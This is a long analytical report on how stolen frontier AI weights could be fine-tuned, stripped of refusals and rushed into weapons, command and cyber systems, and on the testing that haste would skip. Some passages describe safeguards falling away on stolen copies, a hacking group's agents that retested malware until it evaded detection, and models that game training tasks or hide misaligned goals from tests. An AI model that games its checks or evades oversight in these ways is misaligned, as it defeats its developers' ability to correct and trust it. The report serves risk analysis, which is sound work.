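# Accident risk when stolen AI models are rushed into military and critical systems

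## Stolen models and how they could reach weapons and infrastructure

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that train such models usually keep the best ones on computers they control and sell access over the internet. A foreign state that wanted to run one on its own machines for its own forces might try to steal it. It could then build the stolen model into weapons, command systems, infrastructure or hacking operations, possibly without the testing that the developer would have required. The accident risk is the chance that a system built this way does harm its operators did not intend. No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model, let alone fielded one, so the evidence has to come from related cases: leaks, copied outputs, and spies using models through ordinary accounts.

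### What a thief takes and what stays behind

A thief who wants a language model would target its weights, a very large file of learned numbers. The rest of the model is its architecture, a fixed plan of arithmetic steps that use those numbers. During training, a program feeds the model vast amounts of text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the weights encode whatever the model can do. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission.

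In a study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explained why a thief would target them first. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while using such models costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides the weights, the thief needs only computers to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture. An engineer could memorise the architecture and leave with it, or a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. Both models and the prices are long out of date, but running a finished model still costs a tiny fraction of what it takes to train one.

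A thief who has a copy of a model can also change it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning alters what a model does without the expense of training a new one. A navy might fine-tune a general model on its own signals and manuals. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training because it is stored in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model.

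Other protections, namely filters, monitors and limits on access, are run by developers around a model and are not part of its weights. In its system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, the American developer Anthropic (2026) presented Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Their weights are identical, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page document from the company. Fable 5 has broader coverage by classifiers, programs that block dangerous exchanges, while Mythos 5 is open only to invited organisations. Somebody who copied the weights behind either product would have neither set of classifiers. In an earlier version of the system card, Anthropic judged its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break, but a thief could run the weights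 without them. Legitimate testers also leave them off when measuring how well a model can hack, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly describes such tests going wrong.

The developer also loses the ability to monitor a stolen model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company's investigators found a Russian-speaking espionage group using Claude for much of its hacking, against more than 20 organisations, and disrupted the operation. They could do so because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's servers. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, where the developer has no traffic to inspect and no account to close. Monitoring can be limited even on the developer's own systems, though. Anthropic was checking 0.2% of one class of its internal traffic, as ai.rud.is noted.

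A stolen model also misses the developer's later updates. When a developer discovers a fault in a hosted model, it can add a filter, retrain the model, or withdraw it, and the change reaches every user. The stolen copy keeps the fault unless the thief finds and fixes it. The thief may also lack the software that connects the model to files and programs, and the records of what went wrong in testing. An intruder with enough access to a company's network to steal the weights might well take those records too, but they are separate from the weights, so the thief could also miss them.

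### Distillation, borrowed access and open weights

A state can acquire a foreign model's abilities in other ways, which people often discuss as theft. Testifying to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood grouped ordinary espionage and distillation together as ways of taking American AI. Distillation, a common and often legitimate technique, means training one model on the outputs of another. The law and policy site Just Security describes it as a "student" learning to replicate the behaviour of a "teacher", at lower cost than training from scratch. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities but has its own weights, and the people who trained it know what they put in. RAND included distillation among its attacks on weights only because it had defined its subject as theft, copying or mimicry.

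Someone who gains unauthorised access to a hosted model gets only its answers. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences first. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that one of the group was a contractor for Anthropic and that they used earlier leaked information to guess the model's online location. Anthropic's August report appears to describe the same episode. According to ai.rud.is's summary of that report, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key, and could reach the model for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the breach. Nobody accessed the weights, so the intruders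 could no longer use the model once the key stopped working.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Users therefore have what a thief would have, and can legally run the model offline and fine-tune it however they like. RAND excluded published models from its study, reasoning that guarding one copy of a public file is pointless. China has embraced open-weight models, and researchers think this is helping it close the capability gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). A state with access to good open models has less reason to steal closed ones, though how much less depends on how far the open models trail the best closed ones.

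### What is publicly known

RAND listed 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine groups. Many are ordinary hacking methods, such as exploiting unpatched software, cracking passwords or finding a forgotten second copy on a poorly protected server. Others work through suppliers, or through people who are bribed, extorted or planted as job candidates. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND interviewed 32 experts and searched for real uses of each method, and concluded that attackers had already used the vast majority of them, though not necessarily against AI companies. It also sorted attackers into five classes, with the best-resourced state operations at the top, and judged that eight of the methods were likely out of reach for the lower three classes but feasible for the top two.

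Each security level corresponds to a class of attacker, and the leading laboratories do not reach the upper levels. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 of 5. Level 3 keeps out criminals but does not reliably keep out skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair complaint about method. But in August the company had already acknowledged that its protections were not meant to cover state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

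A capable state could probably take a leading model's weights, but no state is publicly confirmed to have done so. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Neither has been confirmed as theft by a state. After the Mythos episode, David Lindner, chief information security officer at the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have breached the model, reasoning that if a random online forum could get in, China could too. That is a guess based on access to a hosted model rather than to its weights. The lack of a confirmed case does not prove much either way. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks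 they knew of had never become public, and a state that had stolen a model would have every reason to keep quiet.

Distillation is much better documented and much more disputed. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that campaigns based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, as reported in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", as quoted by PC Gamer. In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of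 exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies wrote that the companies hid the origin of their requests behind resellers and a grey market of proxy services known as "transfer stations", and that distillation formed the core of the companies' development strategy.

Some of the advisory's dates conflict. It places DeepSeek's extraction between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists as DeepSeek's supposed sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This is more a reason to treat the details with care than to doubt the whole advisory. It makes a more specific charge against Moonshot, that the company used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 output to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot had already denied in July that it built K3 by distillation, and credited its own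 innovations. Beijing rejects the accusations generally, accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and argues that American firms have done similar things. Most important for the question of stolen models, the agencies were describing the taking of outputs rather than the models themselves. They advised American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect a distiller, so that the answers are less useful as training material, which a developer can do only to somebody who is still sending it questions.

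AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, links these practices to the Chinese military. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked the literature and added some two dozen military-linked cases. The most telling example is a 2025 paper from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. That model could then run entirely inside military networks. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and was no longer a frontier model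 when the paper appeared. But the case shows demand for foreign AI capability on machines that foreigners cannot monitor, and stolen weights would meet that demand without the need to train a separate model.

Other papers in the Reuters review are more closely related to weapons. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting decisions even when communications were cut. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Reuters did not say that either team distilled a foreign model, and the technique does not require one. Both are also research papers, so they do not show that either system is in service.

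### From copy to use

A thief has to do several things to turn a stolen file into a working military system, and can do each of them well or badly. The first is to find hardware. RAND estimates that frontier models take up terabytes, so they belong in data centres. American export controls limit China's supply of the most advanced chips, but running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the shortage would mainly limit how many copies could run at once. A drone cannot carry a model that large. To use its abilities in a small weapon, the thief would have to connect the weapon to a data centre by radio, which an enemy can jam, or distil the stolen model into a smaller one, as the Chinese drone researchers did with theirs. The weapon may therefore run a derived model that the stolen model's developer has never seen.

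The next step is fine-tuning the model to teach it military vocabulary, sensor formats and doctrine, and to remove refusals that would interfere with its use. Each change makes the model less like the version the developer tested.

Then the thief connects the model to data and tools. A model by itself turns text or images into more text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a computer command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The Russian group that Anthropic caught had built such workflows. Some agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. If so, agents modified, rebuilt and retested it until nothing detected it. The thief would not need the developer's own software for this, because free public frameworks such as PentAGI already supply much of what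 is needed, according to Anthropic's investigators.

The last step is deciding which actions the system may take before a person approves them. The same model has almost no authority when it writes a summary for a staff officer, but a great deal when it can send orders that nobody reads first. Commanders and officials make this decision, and software permissions put it into effect. Officials and commanders can expand the system's authority little by little without ever deciding to hand over control. In the hacking cases that Anthropic studied, humans typically chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while agents did much of the work in between.

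The number of these steps a thief must take depends on where the model will be used. Cyber operations need the fewest and are therefore the most likely first use, since the work is already text and code, the tools exist, and state hackers have practised on hosted models. Command systems come next. A model could sort intelligence, draft orders or recommend targets with little more than a connection to military databases, and Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists were adapting the reasoning of Western models for tactical decisions as well as for surveillance and cyber warfare. Weapons need small hardware, fast responses and usually a smaller version of the model. Infrastructure here means the thief's own power grid, water supply or railways, since a thief would attack an enemy's through cyber operations. A model could first be used to advise control-room staff and later be given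 the power to change settings on the operational technology, the computers and controllers that run turbines, valves and pumps, where a wrong answer can move machinery.

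## What counts as an accident, and the argument that theft makes accidents more likely

An accident is harm that a system causes without its operators intending it. Operators include the commanders and officials in charge as well as whoever sits at the keyboard. If a model chooses the wrong setting and a pump floods a control room, the flood is plainly an accident. Weapons and hacking tools are harder to judge, because their owners want them to do harm. Operators intend a harm if they aim at it, or if they know that a particular action will cause it and go ahead. If a planner knows that a strike on a barracks will kill the cleaners inside and orders it anyway, those deaths are not an accident.

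### Accidents and other kinds of harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, examined more than 200 cases from a public database of AI incidents and found six routes to harm, three of them intentional. One of the intentional routes is misuse, in which a user turns a system to harmful ends against its developer's wishes. By that standard, every military use of a stolen model is misuse, so whether a resulting harm is an accident depends only on what the thief intended. An attack that works as planned belongs to another intentional route, harm by design, which requires no malfunction. But Hoffmann adds that systems built for harm can also fail and cause harm that is excessive or that nobody wanted.

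Like an accident, sabotage surprises the operators, but someone else intended it. If the developer makes the thief's copy fail, that is an attack, even if the thief's engineers mistake it for a bug.

Harm caused by a model that pursues its own goals is harder to classify. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) calls a model misaligned when its goals, and so its actions, depart from what its developers or users intended. It treats mistakes separately. A misaligned model may be succeeding at a different task from the one its operators set, rather than failing at that task by mistake. The distinction matters because a test that exposes mistakes can miss a model that hides what it is doing. After an incident, though, investigators may not be able to tell whether the model was mistaken or misaligned. Hoffmann had a similar problem with human motives and assumed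 that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. That seems a sensible rule for models too.

Suppose a model labels a school bus as a missile launcher and an officer approves the strike. The deaths are an accident, because the officer meant to destroy a launcher. Calling them an accident excuses nobody, and the officer is still responsible for approving the strike. They are still an accident if the officer knew that the model sometimes mislabels vehicles, since nobody knew that this label was wrong. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle. An officer who approves a hundred labels without looking at them is reckless.

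Suppose state hackers attack a ministry's network and their code also shuts down a hospital. The hackers intended the damage to the ministry. The damage to the hospital is an accident if they did not know it would happen, and a deliberate harm if they knew the hospital shared the network and went ahead. Because one operation can cause both deliberate and accidental harm, each harm has to be classified separately.

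In the last case, a commander orders robotic patrol boats to keep foreign vessels out of a stretch of water, and one of them rams a fishing boat that has drifted in with a dead engine. The patrol boat followed its orders, but the ramming is still an accident because the commander did not intend it. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Washington research institute CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre pointed out that an autonomous system can work without any malfunction and still do something its commander would not have wanted from a human in the same position. A human can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which they thought no AI system of the time could understand. Today's language models can interpret such a sentence, but they may still not act on it sensibly.

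*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) sorts these failures into three categories, which an article on vLex explains. A robustness failure occurs when unexpected inputs make a system malfunction, as might happen with the bus. A specification failure occurs when the system's goal differs subtly from what its designer or operator intended, as with the patrol boat. An assurance failure occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs, which would include malicious code that its creators cannot recall.

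### The argument in five premises

The argument that theft makes accidents more likely runs as follows:

1. The stolen model gives the thief an ability it lacked.
2. The thief hurries to use it, because the advantage fades as newer models appear.
3. Haste cuts testing.
4. The thief nonetheless gives the model authority over consequential actions.
5. Nobody catches the model's errors in time.

Much of the argument that theft makes accidents more likely is older than the worry about stolen models. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued that a military that pursues technological superiority should expect more accidents. Superiority may deter attacks, but deterrence does nothing to prevent accidents. Danzig added that new technology spreads quickly to states whose safety standards are likely to be less ambitious and less well funded. Theft would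 spread it especially fast, because the thief skips the years of development in which the builders learn how their system fails.

Premise 1 is false if the thief can already do the same things with other models. China's military already has some good models. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a US congressional report that describes the military using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training exercises and seeking servers to run such models for a command system. For the premise to hold, a stolen model would have to do something these models cannot, or perform well enough that commanders trust it with work they would not give to the others.

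The case for premise 2 rests on competition. Horowitz and Scharre argued that a military with doubts about a system may still rush it into service if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its rivals are doing the same. They thought this pressure was strongest just before and during wars, but their historical examples are only suggestive. Competition may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second, Germany moved money from proven technologies into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that there was no AI arms race because spending was too low. One estimate put US spending on AI in 2020 at about 0.7% of the defence budget. He worried instead that countries that believed in a race would take shortcuts on safety, which they could do without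 a surge in spending.

More direct evidence comes from a January 2026 memo setting out the AI strategy of the US Department of War (2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He added that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and should have the latest ones in use within 30 days of their public release. This is almost exactly the reasoning of premise 2, although the US government buys its models legally. A thief has an extra reason to hurry, since it would have to steal again to keep up.

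Evidence from China points less clearly to haste. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests they studied had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. That is fast, but they read this as a sign of experiments and prototypes, and prototypes are one way to test an idea before relying on it.

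A thief might also take its time. It could save the model for a war, or find that even an ageing copy is better than anything else it has. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* offers another reason for patience in the nuclear domain: the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI.

The argument also requires that haste reduce testing, which is premise 3. This happened in the American programme for the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft, which, according to Scharre, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a fatal crash. Hegseth's memo includes test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". In a speech that month, he announced a team with authority to waive requirements that are not set by statute, as Lopez reported in *War Department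 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Removing obstacles could lead to fewer tests, but it could also just make them quicker. The premise fails if the thief saves time on contracts and paperwork rather than on testing, or automates its tests so that a short schedule still covers the important conditions.

The Chinese evidence is most divided on Premise 4. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA's official newspaper. The number of articles insisting that a human commander has the final say over AI grew 3.4 times, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while overall coverage of AI grew about 2.6 times. These counts come from keyword searches, and Lim takes them as evidence of the PLA's official position, not of what officers believe. Purges have removed five of the six members whom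 Xi Jinping appointed to the top military commission in 2022. Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes that machines will make up for them.

Probasco and colleagues also found that the PLA sees decision aids as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. A rule that a human must decide offers less protection if an army adopts a model because its officers' judgement is poor, since those same officers must notice when the model is wrong. This would not apply if the thief used the model only for drafting, translation and analysis that competent people then checked.

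Premise 5 concerns whether they would catch the errors. In *Technology Roulette*, Danzig judged the benefit of keeping humans "in the loop" to be "little and declining". Hoffmann gives the civilian example of a testing company that used voice recognition to look for people who had sat an English exam on behalf of visa applicants in Britain. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, an implausibly high rate. Two members of staff had to agree before the company ruled a result invalid, yet they agreed to invalidate more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled thousands of visas as a result.

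The staff who reviewed those recordings were not under fire. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) says that people often defer to a machine's bad advice, especially when time is short or when it is unclear who has the authority to intervene. If a thief's staff lack the developer's records of known faults, they may also not know which answers to doubt. But some errors are easy to catch. A command that fails on a practice network does no harm, and a simple program can stop a drone from leaving a permitted area even when the model's confidence is high. If the thief confines the model to such work, premise 5 is false.

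### Caution, slowness and secrecy

Militaries have good reason to fear unreliable weapons, which can lose them battles, and their caution could undermine several steps of the argument. Horowitz and Scharre themselves wrote that militaries want technology that works, and that existing procedures might cope with AI after some adaptation. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the PLA's newspaper has warned of a "severe threat" from models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes unreliability, a shortage of trustworthy data and a lack of talent as significant obstacles to AI in Chinese command systems, though it also suggests that corruption among senior officers could push leaders to use AI to bypass disloyal officers.

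This caution has limits. Scharre observed that armed forces expect some accidents. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents outside war between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the force. A military also cares most about failures that make it lose battles. It has less incentive to prevent harm to bystanders, which it may not count when judging whether a weapon works.

Slow military procurement is less of a safeguard than it seems. Danzig now faults the Pentagon's rigid structure for neglecting AI and cyber operations, according to ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, which suggests little rush to adopt them. But a programme can be slow overall and still rush a step that needs care. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it entered production before its first test flight, a decision that the Pentagon's own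 acquisition chief later called "acquisition malpractice". Slow procurement is also less of a safeguard for software than for large weapons, because a cyber unit that already runs models on its own servers could quickly swap in a stolen one.

Keeping a theft secret could lower or raise the risk of accidents. A state that wants to hide a theft would let few people use the model and would hesitate to put it in a drone that an enemy might shoot down and examine, so fewer systems would run it. But fewer people would also test it, and engineers who cannot tell colleagues where the model came from will find it harder to discuss its faults. The state could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one with a domestic name and distribute that widely, which would remove much of the limit on its use. No public evidence shows which effect would be larger.

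### Counting accidents

Each of these considerations changes one of four quantities:

Expected accidents = systems fielded × consequential actions per system × chance of error per action × chance the error is not caught

The total covers a fixed period, such as a year. A consequential action is one that will do harm if it is wrong and nobody stops it. Sending a firing order counts, but drafting one for an officer to rewrite does not. Premises 1 and 4 concern the first two quantities, because a thief with a useful new ability will field more systems and let them do more. If premise 3 holds, errors are more likely, and if premise 5 holds, the chance that they go uncaught stays high. Haste has no separate term because it affects the total only through the other quantities.

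The five premises could all be true and accidents could still fall, because a stolen frontier model may make fewer errors than the model it replaces. For accidents to rise, the extra systems, extra actions and weaker checks must outweigh that improvement. If the new model halves the error rate but the state using it lets it take ten times as many actions, accidents still rise fivefold. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, since many incidents involved simple systems that people had designed or deployed carelessly. The baseline for comparison is whatever the state would have used without the theft.

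Multiplying four averages can also give too low a total. The true total is the sum of each system's own product, and it is higher if the systems that take the most actions are also the ones people have least time to check, which is probably the case. Copies of one model also share its faults, so a single unfamiliar input could make many of them fail on the same day after a year without trouble. The expected number of accidents doesn't reflect that risk of simultaneous failure.

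Severity is a separate factor, because a crashed supply drone and a sunken destroyer each count as one accident. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes an accident at sea as one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China. A navy could halve its accidents and still be in more danger if the remaining ones happened near another navy's ships.

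## Testing before use and what haste leaves out

Testing exposes faults that engineers can fix, which lowers the chance of error per action. It also helps commanders estimate how often the system will still fail, so they can decide how much to let it do. A state that rushes a stolen model into service loses some of both benefits, and how much it loses depends on what the tests would have shown.

### Tests by the developer

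A frontier developer begins checking a model during training. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, software sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. If a task has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it. Anthropic reviews its training tasks for such flaws and watches for the habits they produce. In February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, so Anthropic discarded three days of training and went back to a copy saved before the habit appeared. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them.

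Before release, the developer measures what the model can do, for example by having it break into practice computers. It also checks for bad behaviour such as deception or recklessness. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from the model, and engineers use the results to strengthen the safeguards. Outside bodies such as the British government's AI Security Institute also run tests. The developer may release the model to a few partners first. After release, automated monitors search records of the model's work for signs of trouble.

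Developers design most of these tests for general-purpose products. They have little reason to check whether a model can tell a missile launcher from a school bus in an infrared image, so a model could pass every test and still be unfit for that job.

### Tests by a military

Military testers start from a particular use. Planners write requirements for what a weapon must do, where, and against what kind of enemy. In developmental tests, engineers check the design against those requirements. In operational tests, troops use the weapon in conditions close to combat. Safety engineers separately work out how the weapon could injure people or damage property, and officials decide whether to accept the risk that remains.

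The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets public rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and, after a software change, check that the safety features still work. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt class, such as supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks.

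A stolen language model would probably be used first as something like a hacking agent or a planning assistant. The directive covers neither, because it excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, though other Pentagon rules may apply. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the directive's senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the section on testing, and a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

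These rules may already have changed. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that a new version might compress testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. But the memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing high-security AI systems, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported, and Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". When the deadline arrived in early September, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the update as unfinished.

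Much less is public about Chinese practice. Regulations that China's Central Military Commission put into force in February 2022 set out a sequence of performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service. The written sequence resembles the American one, but how units apply it to AI software is not public.

### What a thief could repeat

A thief could repeat most of a developer's late-stage tests. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on as many practice tasks as their computers allow, red-team it, give it to one unit before the others and monitor what it does. A thief could also follow the precautions Anthropic has published for outside testers, which are to state in every prompt which targets and actions the exercise allows, confirm that each task has a solution, and have a monitor stop any run that leaves its bounds. The thief's engineers could also study the model's internal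 workings, which an ordinary customer of a hosted model cannot do.

The thief's engineers cannot make the checks that the developer made during training. If they find that the model cheats, they cannot return to an earlier saved copy unless they stole that too. They can fine-tune the model to suppress the cheating, but without the training records they may not know what caused it or whether the fine-tuning removed it. The developer's published findings would help a little. Anthropic, for example, has released the full transcript of one of its worst incidents.

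Military tests barely depend on the developer. A state that steals a model has its own firing ranges, troops and sensor data, so if it skips operational tests, it does so by choice. It would need to run them however complete the developer's tests had been, and fine-tuning the model makes them more necessary. Under a rule like the Pentagon's, which calls for new tests after a change, the state could not rely on results from the original version.

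### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, a tester sets that chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the approximation holds when *p* is small. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, the total rises to about 47,000.

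Safety engineers already use rates of this order. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the failure rates for safety integrity levels, a scale for how reliably a safety function must work when something calls on it. The 3/*n* rule converts the upper limit of each level into a number of trials:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean trials needed to show the upper limit |
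|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

Engineers test ordinary equipment in trials and also trace how each part could fail and what would follow. Nobody can yet do this tracing reliably for the billions of numbers in a language model, so the evidence has to come mostly from trials. A navy that fired ten missiles a day would need more than eight years to reach 30,000 trials. With enough machines, a hacking agent or a planning tool can go through that many simulated trials in a night, so lack of time is a poor reason not to test one.

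The trials also have to be independent. A team that runs 300 scenarios a hundred times each has 30,000 results, but if the model handles a given scenario much the same way every time, those results may provide little more evidence than 300 would. Even a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means a failure every ten days, on average, in a system that takes 1,000 consequential actions a day.

A larger problem is that the bound applies only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 cases under the tested conditions, but 1% of the cases it meets in use are of a kind nobody tested, and it fails in a fifth of those. Its overall failure rate is then about 1 in 500, roughly twenty times the rate in testing. Another 100,000 trials under the same test conditions would not reveal this. In war, the enemy also partly controls the share of unfamiliar cases and will try to create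 more of whatever confuses the system.

### The dispute over lower thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argue that talk of an AI race is lowering safety standards that took decades to build. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about one a year per 10,000 people. He also held that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks and society should decide how much to accept. The United States developed such limits during a nuclear arms race, so Khlaaf and Myers West argue that competition with China is no reason to abandon them.

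No comparable limits exist for AI. In their view, companies have filled the gap with general benchmarks and red-teaming, which are not tied to any particular use. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do. One of their examples is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate these models for defence but ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf later criticised Pentagon contracts for four commercial models and pointed out that the department had recently halved its operational test office.

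Fewer testers make it more likely that faults get through. But most of this evidence concerns methods and staffing, and does not show how often American systems now fail. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse Israel's military of using commercial models to translate intercepted calls in Gaza for targeting, even though the models were known to be weak in Arabic. If they are right, this is closer to a thief's situation, because an armed force at war was using general models made by someone else for work they had not been shown to do well.

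The counterargument is that delay also gets people killed. When Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, he said Ukraine had shown the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Days later the Pentagon's counter-drone task force made a similar case against slow bureaucracy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A base under nightly drone attack may well be safer with an interceptor that sometimes misfires than with none. Directive 3000.09 itself recognises that a weapon that never fires is useless, and it accepts some risk of this kind by calling for unintended attacks to be kept to an acceptable level.

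Khlaaf and Myers West answer that unreliable systems lose battles too. The two sides are weighing different losses, and a simple calculation shows when testing is worth the wait. Suppose a model stays useful for *L* months, an untested version would bring its owner a net benefit of *b* a month, and *t* months of testing would remove harm worth *r* a month. Testing pays if

*r* × (*L* − *t*) > *b* × *t*

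With three months of testing and a weapon that lasts four years, *r* only has to exceed a fifteenth of *b*. If the model is out of date after a year, *r* has to exceed a third of *b*. A thief whose advantage fades quickly therefore has a rational reason to test less. Haste also makes more sense in some jobs than in others. Crews who fire an interceptor every night see its failures and can correct them, while a command system built for a crisis may show its worst fault the first time it is needed.

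### Faults that tests miss

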